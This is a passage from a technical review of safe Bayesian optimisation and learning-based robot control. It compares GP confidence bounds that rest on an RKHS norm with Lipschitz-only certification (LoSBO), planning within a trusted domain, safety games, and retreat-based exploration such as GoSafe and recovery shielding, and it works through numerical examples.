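Here $\gamma_{A,S}(n)$ is the most information that $n$ measurements in $S$ could give about the targets. The second term is the reducible part, and it goes to zero as $n$ grows for linear, squared exponential and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. For targets inside $S$, the variance falls faster, at the rate $\gamma_{A,S}(n)/n$.

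The theorem assumes that $f$ is a draw from a GP with a known mean and kernel, that the noise is independent and normal with a known variance, and that the information gain grows more slowly than $n$. The basic version also assumes that $A$ and $S$ are finite. The theorem further assumes that measurements have diminishing returns. If $A$ includes all of $S$, this last assumption holds exactly for the entropy rule. If the targets lie entirely outside the accessible set, which is the pure case of extrapolation, it may hold only approximately, and the paper treats that case separately.

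Theorem 3.3 carries the result over to a fixed function of finite RKHS norm, with sub-Gaussian noise and the same conditions on diminishing returns and information gain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ and all targets at once,

$$|f(x)-\mu_n(x)|\le \beta_n\big[\eta_S(x)+\nu_{A,S}(n)\big],$$

where $\nu_{A,S}(n)$ is the square root of the reducible part, and $\beta_n$ is Chowdhury and Gopalan's factor with the actual norm in place of $B$. This is the view of this section in its most developed form, since a single inequality covers both the accessible inputs and the inaccessible ones, and it shows how much of the error more data can remove. It has a weakness outside $S$, however. The factor $\beta_n$ also multiplies the irreducible term, and it keeps growing with the information gain. Where $\eta_S(x)$ is positive, the bound eventually rises again as data accumulate, although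 perfect knowledge of $S$ would limit the error to $\|f\|_k\,\eta_S(x)$.

The rule also applies to safe optimisation with one unknown function for performance and another for safety. The engineer measures only at settings where the lower bound on the safety function is non-negative. Her targets are all the settings that could still prove both safe and best, including some she may not yet try. SafeOpt, by comparison, expands in every direction, even towards settings certain to perform badly. For functions in the RKHS and a non-empty safe start, a further theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that no measurement is unsafe. If the reducible uncertainty also vanishes, the procedure comes within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the best reachable setting. The procedure needs no Lipschitz constant, so the GP band alone extends the safe set.

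Hübotter and colleagues tested the rules on a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional artificial problem, with 10 random seeds each, and on tuning the controller of a simulated quadcopter, with 25 seeds. They compared the rules with several versions of SafeOpt, one of which was given the true Lipschitz constants, and with a method designed only to expand the safe set. Both rules matched or outperformed the best competitor in all three tasks. They outperformed SafeOpt in the one-dimensional and quadcopter tasks, where it expanded the safe set too cautiously, and the expansion-only method in the two-dimensional task. The variance rule performed slightly better overall.

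Neither rule violated a safety constraint, while a method without explicit safety enforcement did. That is encouraging, but 25 quadcopter runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 11% per run. Confidence in a much lower failure probability has to come from the theorem, which depends on the kernel and the norm.

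## The view that safety should rest on limits an engineer can state

These frequentist bounds all need an upper limit $B$ on the RKHS norm, which the engineer must supply before the first trial. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn, Kreisköther and Trimpe doubt that she can, and argue that a guarantee should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect to what they already know about their machine. They propose limits on how fast the function changes and how wrong a reading can be. Their method uses the GP only to decide which safe setting to try next. Fiedler and colleagues restated the case for control engineers in 2025.

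They are concerned with hard safety, where a single unsafe trial could wreck the machine or hurt a patient, so an engineer cannot tune $B$ or $\beta$ by observing a few failures.

### Why an engineer cannot state the norm

Mathematicians understand the RKHS norm well. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, they can write it as an integral over frequencies. In one dimension,

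$$\|f\|_k^2=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int\frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

where $\hat f$ and $\hat k$ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. The smoother the kernel, the faster $\hat k$ falls off at high frequencies, and the more heavily the norm penalises rapid wiggles. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews this formula along with several others. They give good intuition, but its authors know of no practically relevant case in which anyone has used one to turn realistic knowledge of a system into a numerical upper limit.

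A ripple too small to notice can greatly increase a function's norm. Under the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, the ripple $0.01\,e^{-x^2/2}\cos 5x$ has a norm of about 1,900, although it never exceeds 0.01 and its slope stays below 0.06. Adding it to a function with norm 2 would raise the norm to nearly 1,900, yet noise of size 0.1 would easily hide the ripple, and no engineer could tell the two functions apart. The problem is far less severe for rougher kernels. Under the Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2 and the same lengthscale, the ripple's norm is only 0.06. The norm thus depends as much on the kernel as on the machine, so it is an odd thing to ask an engineer for.

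The theorems need an upper limit on the true function's norm, but a finite set of exact readings gives only a lower limit, because the smoothest curve through them never has a larger norm than the true function. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, propose a way to estimate an upper limit from noise-free samples, but they still describe the norm as usually impossible to obtain in practice. New methods continue to assume that the norm is known, including *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), which relaxes the usual conditions on the noise by drawing samples from its distribution.

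### What a guessed factor costs

Most implementations avoid the problem by fixing $\beta$ at a value such as 2. In the experiment described above, which used that value, the bands failed for more than a quarter of the data sets on average, even though the GP had the correct kernel and noise variance.

The preprint and the published version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* differ on whether those bands were tested outside the range of the measurements. The preprint defines the functions on the interval from −2 to 2 but takes the measurements between 0 and 1, which would make the experiment largely a test of extrapolation. In the published version, the functions, the measurements and the grid used for checking all lie between 0 and 1. If the published description is right, as one should presume, the bands failed among the measurements, where GPs are supposed to be most reliable.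 Neither version breaks the failures down by location. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the shortcut, but it doesn't show how the bands perform in extrapolation in particular.

A factor of 2 can fail even there because of the function's norm. For a function of norm 10, the error can reach $10\,\sigma(x)$ before counting noise, while the band allows for only $2\,\sigma(x)$. Many functions never come near that worst case, which is consistent with how much the failure counts vary between functions.

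The same shortcut can cause much larger errors outside the data. Suppose the true function is $f(x)=-10\,k(x,2)$, which has norm 10 if the prior variance is 1. Suppose also that all readings lie between 0 and 1 and that the lengthscale is 0.14, as in the experiment. The function is then smaller than a billionth in magnitude at every measured input, so the readings are just noise around zero. At $x=2$ the GP predicts about 0, plus or minus 2, while the true value is −10. At any realistic noise level, taking more readings between 0 and 1 would not reveal the mistake, however many were taken.

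A band that fails somewhere does not always lead to an unsafe trial, but it often did in the SafeOpt runs described above, where a factor of 2 led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The safety threshold was slightly below the function's average, so part of the interval was unsafe. Real-β-SafeOpt is SafeOpt with the scaling factor that follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. On the same function, it had no unsafe runs in 10,000 when the norm limit was the true norm, 10, and $\delta=1\%$, but it had 1,338 when the norm limit was 2.5.

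They picked this function because SafeOpt did badly on it. That is fair when refuting a guarantee, which has to hold for every function the assumptions allow, but the 29% failure rate is not typical. The average failure rates over 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each, are much lower.

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
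| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance is the function's value at the setting the method finally recommends, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%. The last row shows the authors' own method.

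In the second row, the average failure rate of 0.859% would satisfy an engineer who had asked for at most 1%, but the rate on the worst function was more than thirteen times that limit. The next two rows show why she cannot just choose a very large $B$. At twice the true norm, more than two thirds of the runs never got started, and nobody has enough intuition for the norm to know what a cautious value would be.

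Users of the shortcut report many successful applications on real hardware. The authors accept those reports and conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, behaves cautiously but does not ensure hard safety. That may be enough for a robot that can survive an occasional crash.

### Certifying from a reading and a slope

Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) changes one step of SafeOpt. Suppose the engineer has measured at $x'$ and obtained the reading $y$. She knows that the noise never exceeds $E$ in size and that the function never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. LoSBO certifies every input $x$ for which

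$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h,$$

where $d$ is the distance and $h$ the safety threshold. An input that has passed once stays certified. The proof takes three lines:

$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(x')-L\,d(x,x')\qquad\text{because } f \text{ has Lipschitz constant } L,$$

$$f(x')\ \ge\ y-E\qquad\text{because the noise is at most } E,$$

$$f(x)\ \ge\ y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h\qquad\text{by combining the two and applying the test.}$$

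If $L$ and $E$ are valid and the starting settings are safe, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting. The proof doesn't use the kernel, $\beta$ or any probability. The original SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant to step outwards, but it starts each step from the lower edge of the GP band, whereas LoSBO starts from the measured value. If the band is wrong, SafeOpt can therefore certify an unsafe setting as safe.

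In the running example, let the reading at zero be $y=1$, with $E=0.1$, $L=2$ and $h=0$. The certified radius is

$$\frac{y-E-h}{L}=\frac{1-0.1}{2}=0.45 .$$

SafeOpt with a valid band reached 0.21 from the same reading and the same Lipschitz constant. Repeating the measurement at zero helps LoSBO very little, because if the true value there is 1, no reading can exceed 1.1 and the radius can never exceed 0.5.

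LoSBO has to take readings at new inputs to extend the safe region. Suppose the true function is $1-x$ and the readings are exact. From zero the engineer may go to 0.45, where she reads 0.55 and can go another 0.225. At 0.675 she reads 0.325 and can go another 0.1125. Each step is half the previous one, so she approaches 0.9, where the function has fallen to 0.1 and the allowance for noise leaves no room for another step. The inputs between 0.9 and 1 are safe, but with exact readings LoSBO will never certify them.

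If a certified setting is only just safe, noise can push the reading below the threshold $h$ and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. When the noise is at most $E_0$, choosing $E=2E_0$ prevents this, because every reading at a certified setting is then at least $h$. In the example, that choice shrinks the radius from 0.45 to 0.40.

The rule can also use knowledge that a single slope doesn't capture well. The engineer may replace $L\,d(x,x')$ with any continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero and is sure to cover the drop. The noise limit may also differ between inputs, change over time or be larger in one direction than the other. The three-line proof stays the same.

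### Deterministic bounds that keep the norm

The idea of bounding a function from its slope and a noise limit is much older than LoSBO. Milanese and Novara popularised it in 2004 for identifying models of dynamical systems from data, and engineers in that field have used it ever since.

Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, combine the hard noise limit with a limit on the RKHS norm. For each input $x$ they compute the lowest value that any admissible function could take there,

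$$\min_f\ f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|f\|_k\le B,\quad |f(x_i)-y_i|\le E\ \text{ for all } i,$$

and the highest value in the same way. They prove that this search over infinitely many functions reduces to a finite convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. Nothing narrower would be valid under the same assumptions. The noise may even be a constant bias, and new data can only tighten the band.

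With $B=2$ and the single reading from the example, their lower bound stays above zero out to a distance of 0.48. The probabilistic band with the same norm limit reached only 0.14. LoSBO, which uses the norm limit only for the slope of 2 it implies, reached 0.45. In this example, most of LoSBO's advantage over the probabilistic band therefore comes from the hard limit on the noise. An engineer who somehow knew $B$ could do slightly better with their bound, so the case for LoSBO depends on her not knowing $B$.

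### How well LoSBO explores

LoSBO was certain to have a clean safety record in the table, because the experimenters gave it valid limits. More surprisingly, it also found better settings than Real-β-SafeOpt, which had the correct kernel, norm, Lipschitz constant and noise level. The authors attribute this to LoSBO's freedom to be optimistic. It chose its trials with $\beta=2$, which is far too small for a valid band on functions of norm 10, but an invalid band in LoSBO can at worst waste trials.

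One setting probably explains part of the gap. In the main comparison the noise never exceeded 0.01, and LoSBO subtracted 0.02 from each reading. According to the appendix, the GP used a noise variance of 0.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation ten times the largest possible error. With that variance, a norm limit of 10 and a prior variance of 1, Real-β-SafeOpt has to subtract about 1.03 from its prediction at an input it has measured once. A noise variance of 0.0001 would have been equally valid and would have reduced this to 0.14, so the method could probably have started more often.

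Both methods were also tested with wrong kernels. With a lengthscale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt tried unsafe settings and lost more performance than LoSBO did. With a lengthscale five times too short, both methods explored less effectively. Using a squared exponential kernel on functions built from a Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2 made almost no difference to performance. However, such functions have no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so the guarantee of Real-β-SafeOpt no longer applied, and there was no visible sign of this.

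SafeOpt and LoSBO both work through a finite list of settings, and a grid fine enough to be useful becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant of LoSBO, LoS-GP-UCB, therefore uses the fact that LoSBO's certified set is a union of balls around measured inputs. It finds the point with the highest value of $\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$ in each ball and tries the best of these points. In one dimension, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Tests in two, six and ten dimensions compared it only with random search and used a Lipschitz constant computed from the test function itself.

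SafeOpt has a theorem that it will eventually find the best reachable setting, but LoSBO does not. The proof requires the safety test to use the GP band, and LoSBO's test does not use it. Its authors suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in contrived cases, although they never saw it happen. LoSBO tries a setting near the edge of the certified set only if the upper edge of the GP band is high enough to allow a good reading there. If the band is falsely low, LoSBO will not try the setting and will settle for a worse one. The engineer can respond by raising $\beta$ in the middle of a run, which takes more trials but does not make the run less safe. Under SafeOpt she could not adjust $\beta$ so freely, because lowering it could certify unsafe settings.

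### When the stated limits are wrong

Normal noise has no upper limit, so strictly speaking no $E$ is valid for it. If the noise really is normal, the engineer can easily deal with this by setting $E$ at enough standard deviations. Only a reading that is too high can produce a false certificate. With $E$ at three standard deviations, the chance of at least one reading that is too high by more than $E$ is 2.7% in 20 trials and 74% in 1,000. With $E$ at five standard deviations, it is 0.03% in 1,000 trials. Faulty sensors are a harder problem, because a single reading that is far too high can certify a large region. Scharnhorst and colleagues point out that new samples can also contradict a noise limit taken from historical data, in which case the engineer at least knows that she has to raise it.

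The Lipschitz constant is the more serious worry. If the true function is $\cos 5x$, the value $L=2$ is too low, and the certified radius of 0.45 includes inputs beyond 0.31 where the function is negative. With the correct value of 5, the radius is 0.18 and every input in it is safe. A Lipschitz constant that is too low can therefore certify unsafe inputs, just as a norm bound that is too low can. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests the norm-based method with bounds that are too low and too high, but it always gives its own method, LoSBO, a constant slightly above the true one, so its experiments do not measure how often LoSBO fails in this way.

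Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the Lipschitz constant $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and they leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the value is reliable. Hard safety rules out estimating $L$ from trials on the real machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. Fiedler and his co-authors concede in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that engineers rarely know the exact constant, and that a very cautious upper bound restricts exploration just as a very cautious norm bound does. Wenzel and colleagues, including Fiedler, add that researchers have to work out the Lipschitz approach separately for each application and that it gives up much of the theory available for kernels.

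When an engineer knows too little to state a maximum slope, *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) derives a probabilistic Lipschitz constant from the GP prior, using the result of Lederer and colleagues. The safety limit is then only as reliable as the prior's lengthscale, whereas the Lipschitz view was meant to base it on something the engineer could state. For example, under a squared exponential prior with lengthscale 1 and variance 1, the slope at any input has a standard deviation of 1, but $\cos 5x$ reaches a slope of −5.

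Even so, a limit on the slope has two advantages over a limit on the norm outside the data. First, engineers can discuss it in physical terms. One can estimate how much the temperature could rise if she opened a valve by one more degree, and a colleague can dispute her estimate. Second, the proof uses $L$ only between a measured input and the inputs it certifies, whereas the norm is a single number for the whole domain. In the example, the limit has to hold within 0.45 of the reading, and the function's behavior further away doesn't matter until the procedure gets there.

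Each step takes the procedure into a region where nobody has checked the slope. A robot arm moving freely may show a contact force that hardly changes with position, but when the arm touches a table, the force rises steeply within a millimetre. Readings from free motion would support a small $L$ right up to the point of contact. An engineer who knows about the table can allow for it, but one who doesn't will certify as safe a motion that hits it.

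## The view that the system should stay near its data or be able to retreat

An engineer who knows nothing about the table can still protect her robot arm by keeping it close to motions she has already recorded, or by letting it go further only if it can always get back. On this view, a learned model can be trusted only near its data, and neither an error band nor a slope limit makes up for missing measurements. The engineer works more on controlling where the system goes than on predicting what would happen elsewhere.

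### Planning inside a trusted domain

The more cautious option is to stay within the region of the training data. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) built a path planner that does this. The robot's state $x$ changes in discrete steps according to $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$, where $u$ is the control input and $f$ is unknown. They fit a neural network $g$ to recorded transitions to approximate $f$, but their argument holds for any model, including the posterior mean of a GP.

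Write $z=(x,u)$ for a new pair of state and control, $\bar z$ for a recorded pair, and $L$ for the Lipschitz constant of the model's error $f-g$. Then

$$\|f(z)-g(z)\|\ \le\ \|f(\bar z)-g(\bar z)\|+L\,\|z-\bar z\| .$$

The engineer can compute the first term on the right, because she knows what happened at $\bar z$. The second term grows with distance from the data. The trusted domain $D$ is the union of balls of radius $r$ around the recorded pairs, leaving out pairs where the model fits badly. If $e$ is the largest error at any recorded pair in $D$, and $b$ is the largest distance from a point of $D$ to the nearest such pair, the model's error anywhere in $D$ is at most

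$$\epsilon=e+L\,b .$$

In a one-dimensional illustration, a training error of 0.116, a gap of 0.363 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.192 give $\epsilon=0.186$.

Unlike LoSBO's Lipschitz constant, this one describes the model's error rather than the system, so a good model can make it small even for a robot that responds sharply. It also has to hold only inside $D$, where the engineer has samples from which to estimate it. Knuth and colleagues draw many random pairs of points from $D$, compute the slope of the error between the points in each pair, and keep the largest. They repeat this many times. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that these largest slopes approach one of three standard distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end, which in this case equals the Lipschitz constant. The method fits that distribution, tests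 the fit, and adds a margin so that the estimate is high enough with a chosen probability, 97.5% in the experiments.

The full guarantee needs three such constants, so it holds for all future runs together with probability $0.975^3$, about 93%. This figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely many sampled pairs, and passing a goodness-of-fit test means only that the test found no evidence against the reverse Weibull. If the error has a steep feature narrower than the gaps between samples, the estimate can miss it. The method also requires collecting independent samples throughout $D$ without causing damage.

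The planner keeps every step of the path at least $\epsilon$ inside the border of $D$, because the real robot may land up to $\epsilon$ away from where the model predicts. If $L<1$ and $r>e/(1-L)$, it can verify this by finding a single recorded pair within $r-\epsilon$. At each step it also checks that some permitted control would, according to the model, bring the robot back onto the planned path in one step. The robot then begins and ends every step within $\epsilon$ of the plan, so errors do not accumulate. Requiring a return in one step is demanding, because the robot needs at least as many independent controls as it has state variables and its motion must be free of randomness.

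Knuth and colleagues compared the planner in simulation with an ordinary one that used the same feedback but ignored the trusted domain. To give the ordinary planner an advantage, they also ran it with a model trained on more data and counted the better of its two results.

| Simulated system | Error bound $\epsilon$ | Worst deviation from the plan, trusted domain | Worst deviation, ordinary planner |
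|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor with six controls | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The planner also steered the quadrotor past obstacles in 500 runs and the arm past a table in 20 runs, without a collision. The worst deviation in the arm runs was 0.107, just inside the bound. Both planners had access to the same model, so the large difference between their results comes from where they let the robot go. Feedback also mattered. In the two-dimensional system, when the robot followed plans without correction, it drifted to the border of the trusted domain and then out, even though the plans lay wholly inside, and it ended with large errors, 12.8 on average.

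Coverage is expensive. The quadrotor's model needed nine million recorded transitions for a modest region around hovering flight.

### A game that marks the point of no return

A system that can always retreat does not need such dense coverage, but the engineer must know which states it can retreat from, even though the model is uncertain. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) compute these states with the help of a GP in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*.

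Their main example is a quadrotor that learns to fly up and down between a floor and a ceiling. Its state consists of altitude and vertical velocity. A simple physical model predicts the acceleration from the motor thrust, and an unknown disturbance $d(x)$ accounts for everything the model leaves out. The difference between measured and predicted acceleration gives a noisy reading of $d$ at the current state. A GP fitted to these readings supplies an interval for every state,

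$$\hat D(x)=[\,\mu(x)-z\,\sigma(x),\ \mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\,],$$

with $z=1.96$ for a probability of 95% at each state separately.

Fisac and colleagues then treat safety as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent, who tries to drive the vehicle into the floor or ceiling by choosing any disturbance in $\hat D(x)$ at each moment. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the nearer of the two, counted as negative beyond them. The value of the game, $V(x)$, is the smallest $l$ that the vehicle will ever reach from $x$ if both sides play optimally. The safe set consists of the states where $V(x)\ge 0$, from which the controller can keep the vehicle safe forever, provided that the real disturbance stays within $\hat D(x)$.

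To find $V$, a computer starts from $V=l$ at a distant final time $T$ and works backwards on a grid of states, solving

$$\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d\in\hat D(x)}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\,f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0 .$$

The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding the current distance to the limits. The second lowers $V$ wherever the opponent can push the vehicle towards a worse state whatever the controller does. Once $V$ stops changing, it defines both the safe set and the safe controller, which picks the thrust that raises $V$ fastest against the worst permitted disturbance. The learning algorithm can choose any thrust while $V(x)>0$, and the safe controller takes over when $V(x)$ reaches zero.

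Where the GP has little data, $\hat D(x)$ is wide and the opponent is strong, so the safe set tends to shrink towards states with more data. This happens automatically, so the engineer does not have to define a trusted domain by hand. But the safe set is only as reliable as the GP's stated uncertainty. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the flights used only two.

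### Checking the model during flight

Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, and in the meantime new readings may contradict the old interval. Fisac and colleagues' method therefore repeatedly computes the probability, given all readings so far, that the interval $\hat D$ used to compute the current safe set is still correct. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if the system is deep inside the safe set.

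They offer two versions of the check. The global one rests on a useful fact about the contours of $V$, which are the sets of states where $V$ equals some constant $\alpha$. A vehicle that moves continuously cannot get from a high value of $V$ to a negative one without crossing every contour in between. If the real disturbance lies within the interval all along just one of those contours, the safe controller can hold the vehicle there, however wrong the model is elsewhere. The global confidence is the probability that such a contour exists:

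$$\gamma(x)=\mathbb P\big(\text{for some }\alpha\in[0,V(x)],\ d(x')\in\hat D(x')\text{ wherever }V(x')=\alpha\ \big|\ \text{all readings}\big).$$

If the GP is right, intervening when $\gamma$ falls to a threshold $\gamma_0$ gives a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for all time. But $\gamma$ is hard to compute, because standard numerical methods can handle only about 25 points at once. Fisac and colleagues therefore suggest sampling 25 points on each of several contours and using the best contour. Intervals of 95% are too narrow, because all 25 have to hold at once. If the disturbances at those points were nearly independent, each interval would need a probability of 99.8% for the joint probability to reach 95%.

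The local check looks only at the state the vehicle is in:

$$\lambda(x)=\mathbb P\big(d(x)\in\hat D(x)\ \big|\ \text{all readings}\big).$$

For a 95% interval, $\lambda$ starts at 95% everywhere. If new readings shift the GP's prediction at $x$ by one standard deviation, $\lambda$ falls to 83%. A shift of two lowers it to 48%, and a shift of three to 15%. These figures assume that the new readings leave the standard deviation unchanged, an approximation that the flights used. The calculation is fast enough to run on board, but its guarantee is weak. With probability at least $\lambda$, the safe controller will not let $V$ fall at this moment. The guarantee does not cover the states the vehicle will pass through next, and Fisac and colleagues describe the check as a useful heuristic.

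All the flights with a check used the local one. In the first flight, which had no check, the learning algorithm began with every setting at zero and let the quadrotor drop. The safe controller repeatedly caught it above the floor, and after about a minute the algorithm was roughly following its target altitude. The retreat worked in this flight under a cautious fixed limit of ±1.5 m/s² on the disturbance.

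The second flight began with the same limit and then replaced it with a GP fitted to the first 10 seconds of data. With so few readings, the GP's interval was too narrow beyond its data, and the new safe set was too large. The check compensated for this error. Confidence fell as the readings approached the edge of the interval, and the safe controller kept the vehicle away from the floor until a GP fitted to 20 seconds of data produced a smaller set.

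In the third experiment, a fan on the floor began to blow at the quadrotor after about 45 seconds, more strongly the lower it flew. With the check running, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without the check, it hit the ground several times. The two flights differed only in the check, so this is good evidence that it helps. However, the evidence comes from one reported flight of each kind, on a slow path, and the disturbance strengthened gradually as the quadrotor descended, which gives more warning than most engineers can count on.

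### Exploring with a way back

A tested way to retreat also lets an engineer try settings that no bound could certify as safe. SafeOpt does not allow this, because it assumes that a trial cannot be interrupted. That assumption is needlessly strict for a robot, because a controller that starts to fail usually takes some time to cause damage.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses that time. Its GP predicts safety from both the controller's settings and the state in which a trial starts. The method works in three stages.

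1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state, until it has nothing left to gain there.
2. It varies the starting state as well, still taking only certified steps. This produces a map of states, with at least one controller for each that should keep the robot safe from there.
3. It tries settings anywhere, including ones that may be unsafe, and watches the state. If the robot reaches the border of the mapped states, a backup controller from the map takes over. If the trial ends without an intervention, the new settings join the safe set, and the first two stages start again from there.

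In the third stage, the settings may be far from all the data, but the robot's state always stays within the region the data covers. The method extrapolates only over settings because it can recover from a mistake there, but not from a mistake about the state.

The safety theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ and requires a bound on the RKHS norm, valid Lipschitz constants and continuous monitoring of the state. A second theorem is that GoSafe eventually finds the best reachable settings to within a chosen precision. These settings are the best overall only if the robot stays inside the mapped states while using them.

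Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor has to balance by swinging a horizontal arm. They tuned two settings of the controller. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, the third stage found a separate safe region with slightly better performance than SafeOpt could reach. Most trials in that stage ended in an intervention, and the pole did not fall in any run. A rival method that only discourages failures found a similar optimum in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but the pole fell 10 and 7 times. The absence of falls with GoSafe is encouraging, although its modest gain took over a hundred additional trials. The theorem does not cover these runs, because the experimenters fixed the GP's scaling factor at 3. They also measured the state only 50 times a second, so the backup had to take over some way before the border.

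GoSafe switches when the robot reaches a border. A controller can instead check before each action that it will still be able to retreat afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this for a learning algorithm that proposes actions. The engineer supplies a simple backup controller and a small set of states within which that controller is known to keep the system forever. A GP learns how the system moves. For each proposed action, the method predicts the next state and the states that would follow if the backup controller took over, each with a region of uncertainty. The action goes ahead only if all these regions lie within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup controller's set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

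Goodall computes the regions by formula. Simulating random paths instead would take about 46,000 paths per action to check for a failure probability of one in 10,000. With that failure probability allowed at each step, the stated probability of staying safe is at least 98% over 200 steps and 90% over 1,000. These figures look too high, because the method sets the size of each region at 3.82 standard deviations, which is right for a single variable. With four variables, a region of that size contains 99.4% of a normal distribution instead of 99.99%.

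In ten simulated tasks with five runs each, the trained system committed no safety violations, and in seven tasks it earned at least as much reward as any other method that was equally safe. Two standard methods that limit violations only on average were unsafe in most tasks. But Goodall measured these results at the end of training. Early in training, while the GP was still poorly calibrated, the system violated its limits. The GP has to extrapolate most in this phase, and the safety theorem assumes that its uncertainty estimates are already valid then.

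One of the tasks shows that a poor backup controller can keep a robot from doing its job. The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with eleven state variables, and its backup controller could hold it upright only very near one posture. The method judged almost every other state unrecoverable, so the backup controller acted at every step. As a result, the robot got a perfect score for staying upright but never hopped.

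### Learning a way out under pressure

Most of these methods need a backup controller before they start. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need one. When no action passes the safety test, the controller experiments while running until one does.

The test uses a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is non-negative exactly on the safe states. An action is acceptable if $h$ does not fall too fast, $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha(h)$ shrinks to zero as $h$ does. The system must therefore approach the border of the safe states more and more slowly. A GP model of the motion gives lower and upper bounds on $\dot h$ for each action. If the lower bound passes the test with a margin of $\epsilon/2$ for at least one action, the controller picks the passing action closest to what the user wanted. If no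 action passes, it applies the one with the highest upper bound for a short time $\Delta t$, measures the result, updates the GP and tests again.

The optimistic choice makes sense because of a strong assumption: in every state, some action meets the condition with a margin of at least $\epsilon$. An action that looks promising either turns out to work or yields a reading that counts against it, and the controller moves on to the next. The system hardly moves between readings, so they all concern nearly the same state. The search ends in time if the number of readings $N$ and the interval between them satisfy

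$$N>\frac{32\,\beta_N^2L_h^2}{\epsilon^2\ln(1+R^{-2})}\sum_i\gamma_{i,N},\qquad \Delta t<\frac{\epsilon}{L_\alpha L_h\,v\,N},$$

where $v$ is the system's maximum speed, $L_h$ and $L_\alpha$ are Lipschitz constants of $h$ and $\alpha$, $R$ is the noise level, and $\gamma_{i,N}$ is the maximum information gain for state variable $i$. (The published theorem has the second inequality the wrong way round, but the explanation that follows it calls for frequent sampling, which the argument needs.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system then never leaves the safe states.

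The controller must take readings quickly. With one state variable, a norm limit of 2, noise of 0.1, $\delta=1\%$, an information gain of 10, and everything else set to 1, the formula requires about 450 readings, 2.2 milliseconds apart. Halving the margin $\epsilon$ makes the required sampling rate at least eight times higher, because the controller needs four times as many readings in half the time.

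Capone and colleagues report simulations in which a car's cruise control and a quadcopter stayed safe despite starting with no data and no physical model. The method therefore doesn't require the system to be able to retreat, but the engineer must know in advance the maximum speed, a barrier function that works for a system she cannot yet describe, and a limit on the RKHS norm, which Fiedler and colleagues doubt anyone can state.

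### How a retreat can fail

A check that uses the same GP as the safe set relies on the same assumptions. In the running example, with its single exact reading at zero, suppose the true function is $\cos 5x$. The GP's 95% interval at $x=0.4$ runs from 0.17 to 1.68, but the true value is −0.42. The check cannot detect this error until the system takes another reading. Suppose the system now moves to $x=0.2$ and gets a reading of 0.54, where the GP had predicted 0.98. Under the updated GP, the probability that the old interval holds at 0.4 drops from 95% to 5%, so this one reading is enough to trigger the retreat. But the updated GP is also wrong. It predicts 0.08 at $x=0.4$ with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the true value is nine standard deviations away. The check can thus detect that the old model has failed without making the new one reliable, and an engineer who resumed exploration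 with the updated GP would be relying on a wrong interval.

Refitting the lengthscale would help, but Fisac and colleagues keep such hyperparameters fixed between updates of the safe set because refitting takes too long in flight. Until the next update, even readings far from the GP's predictions do not widen its confidence band.

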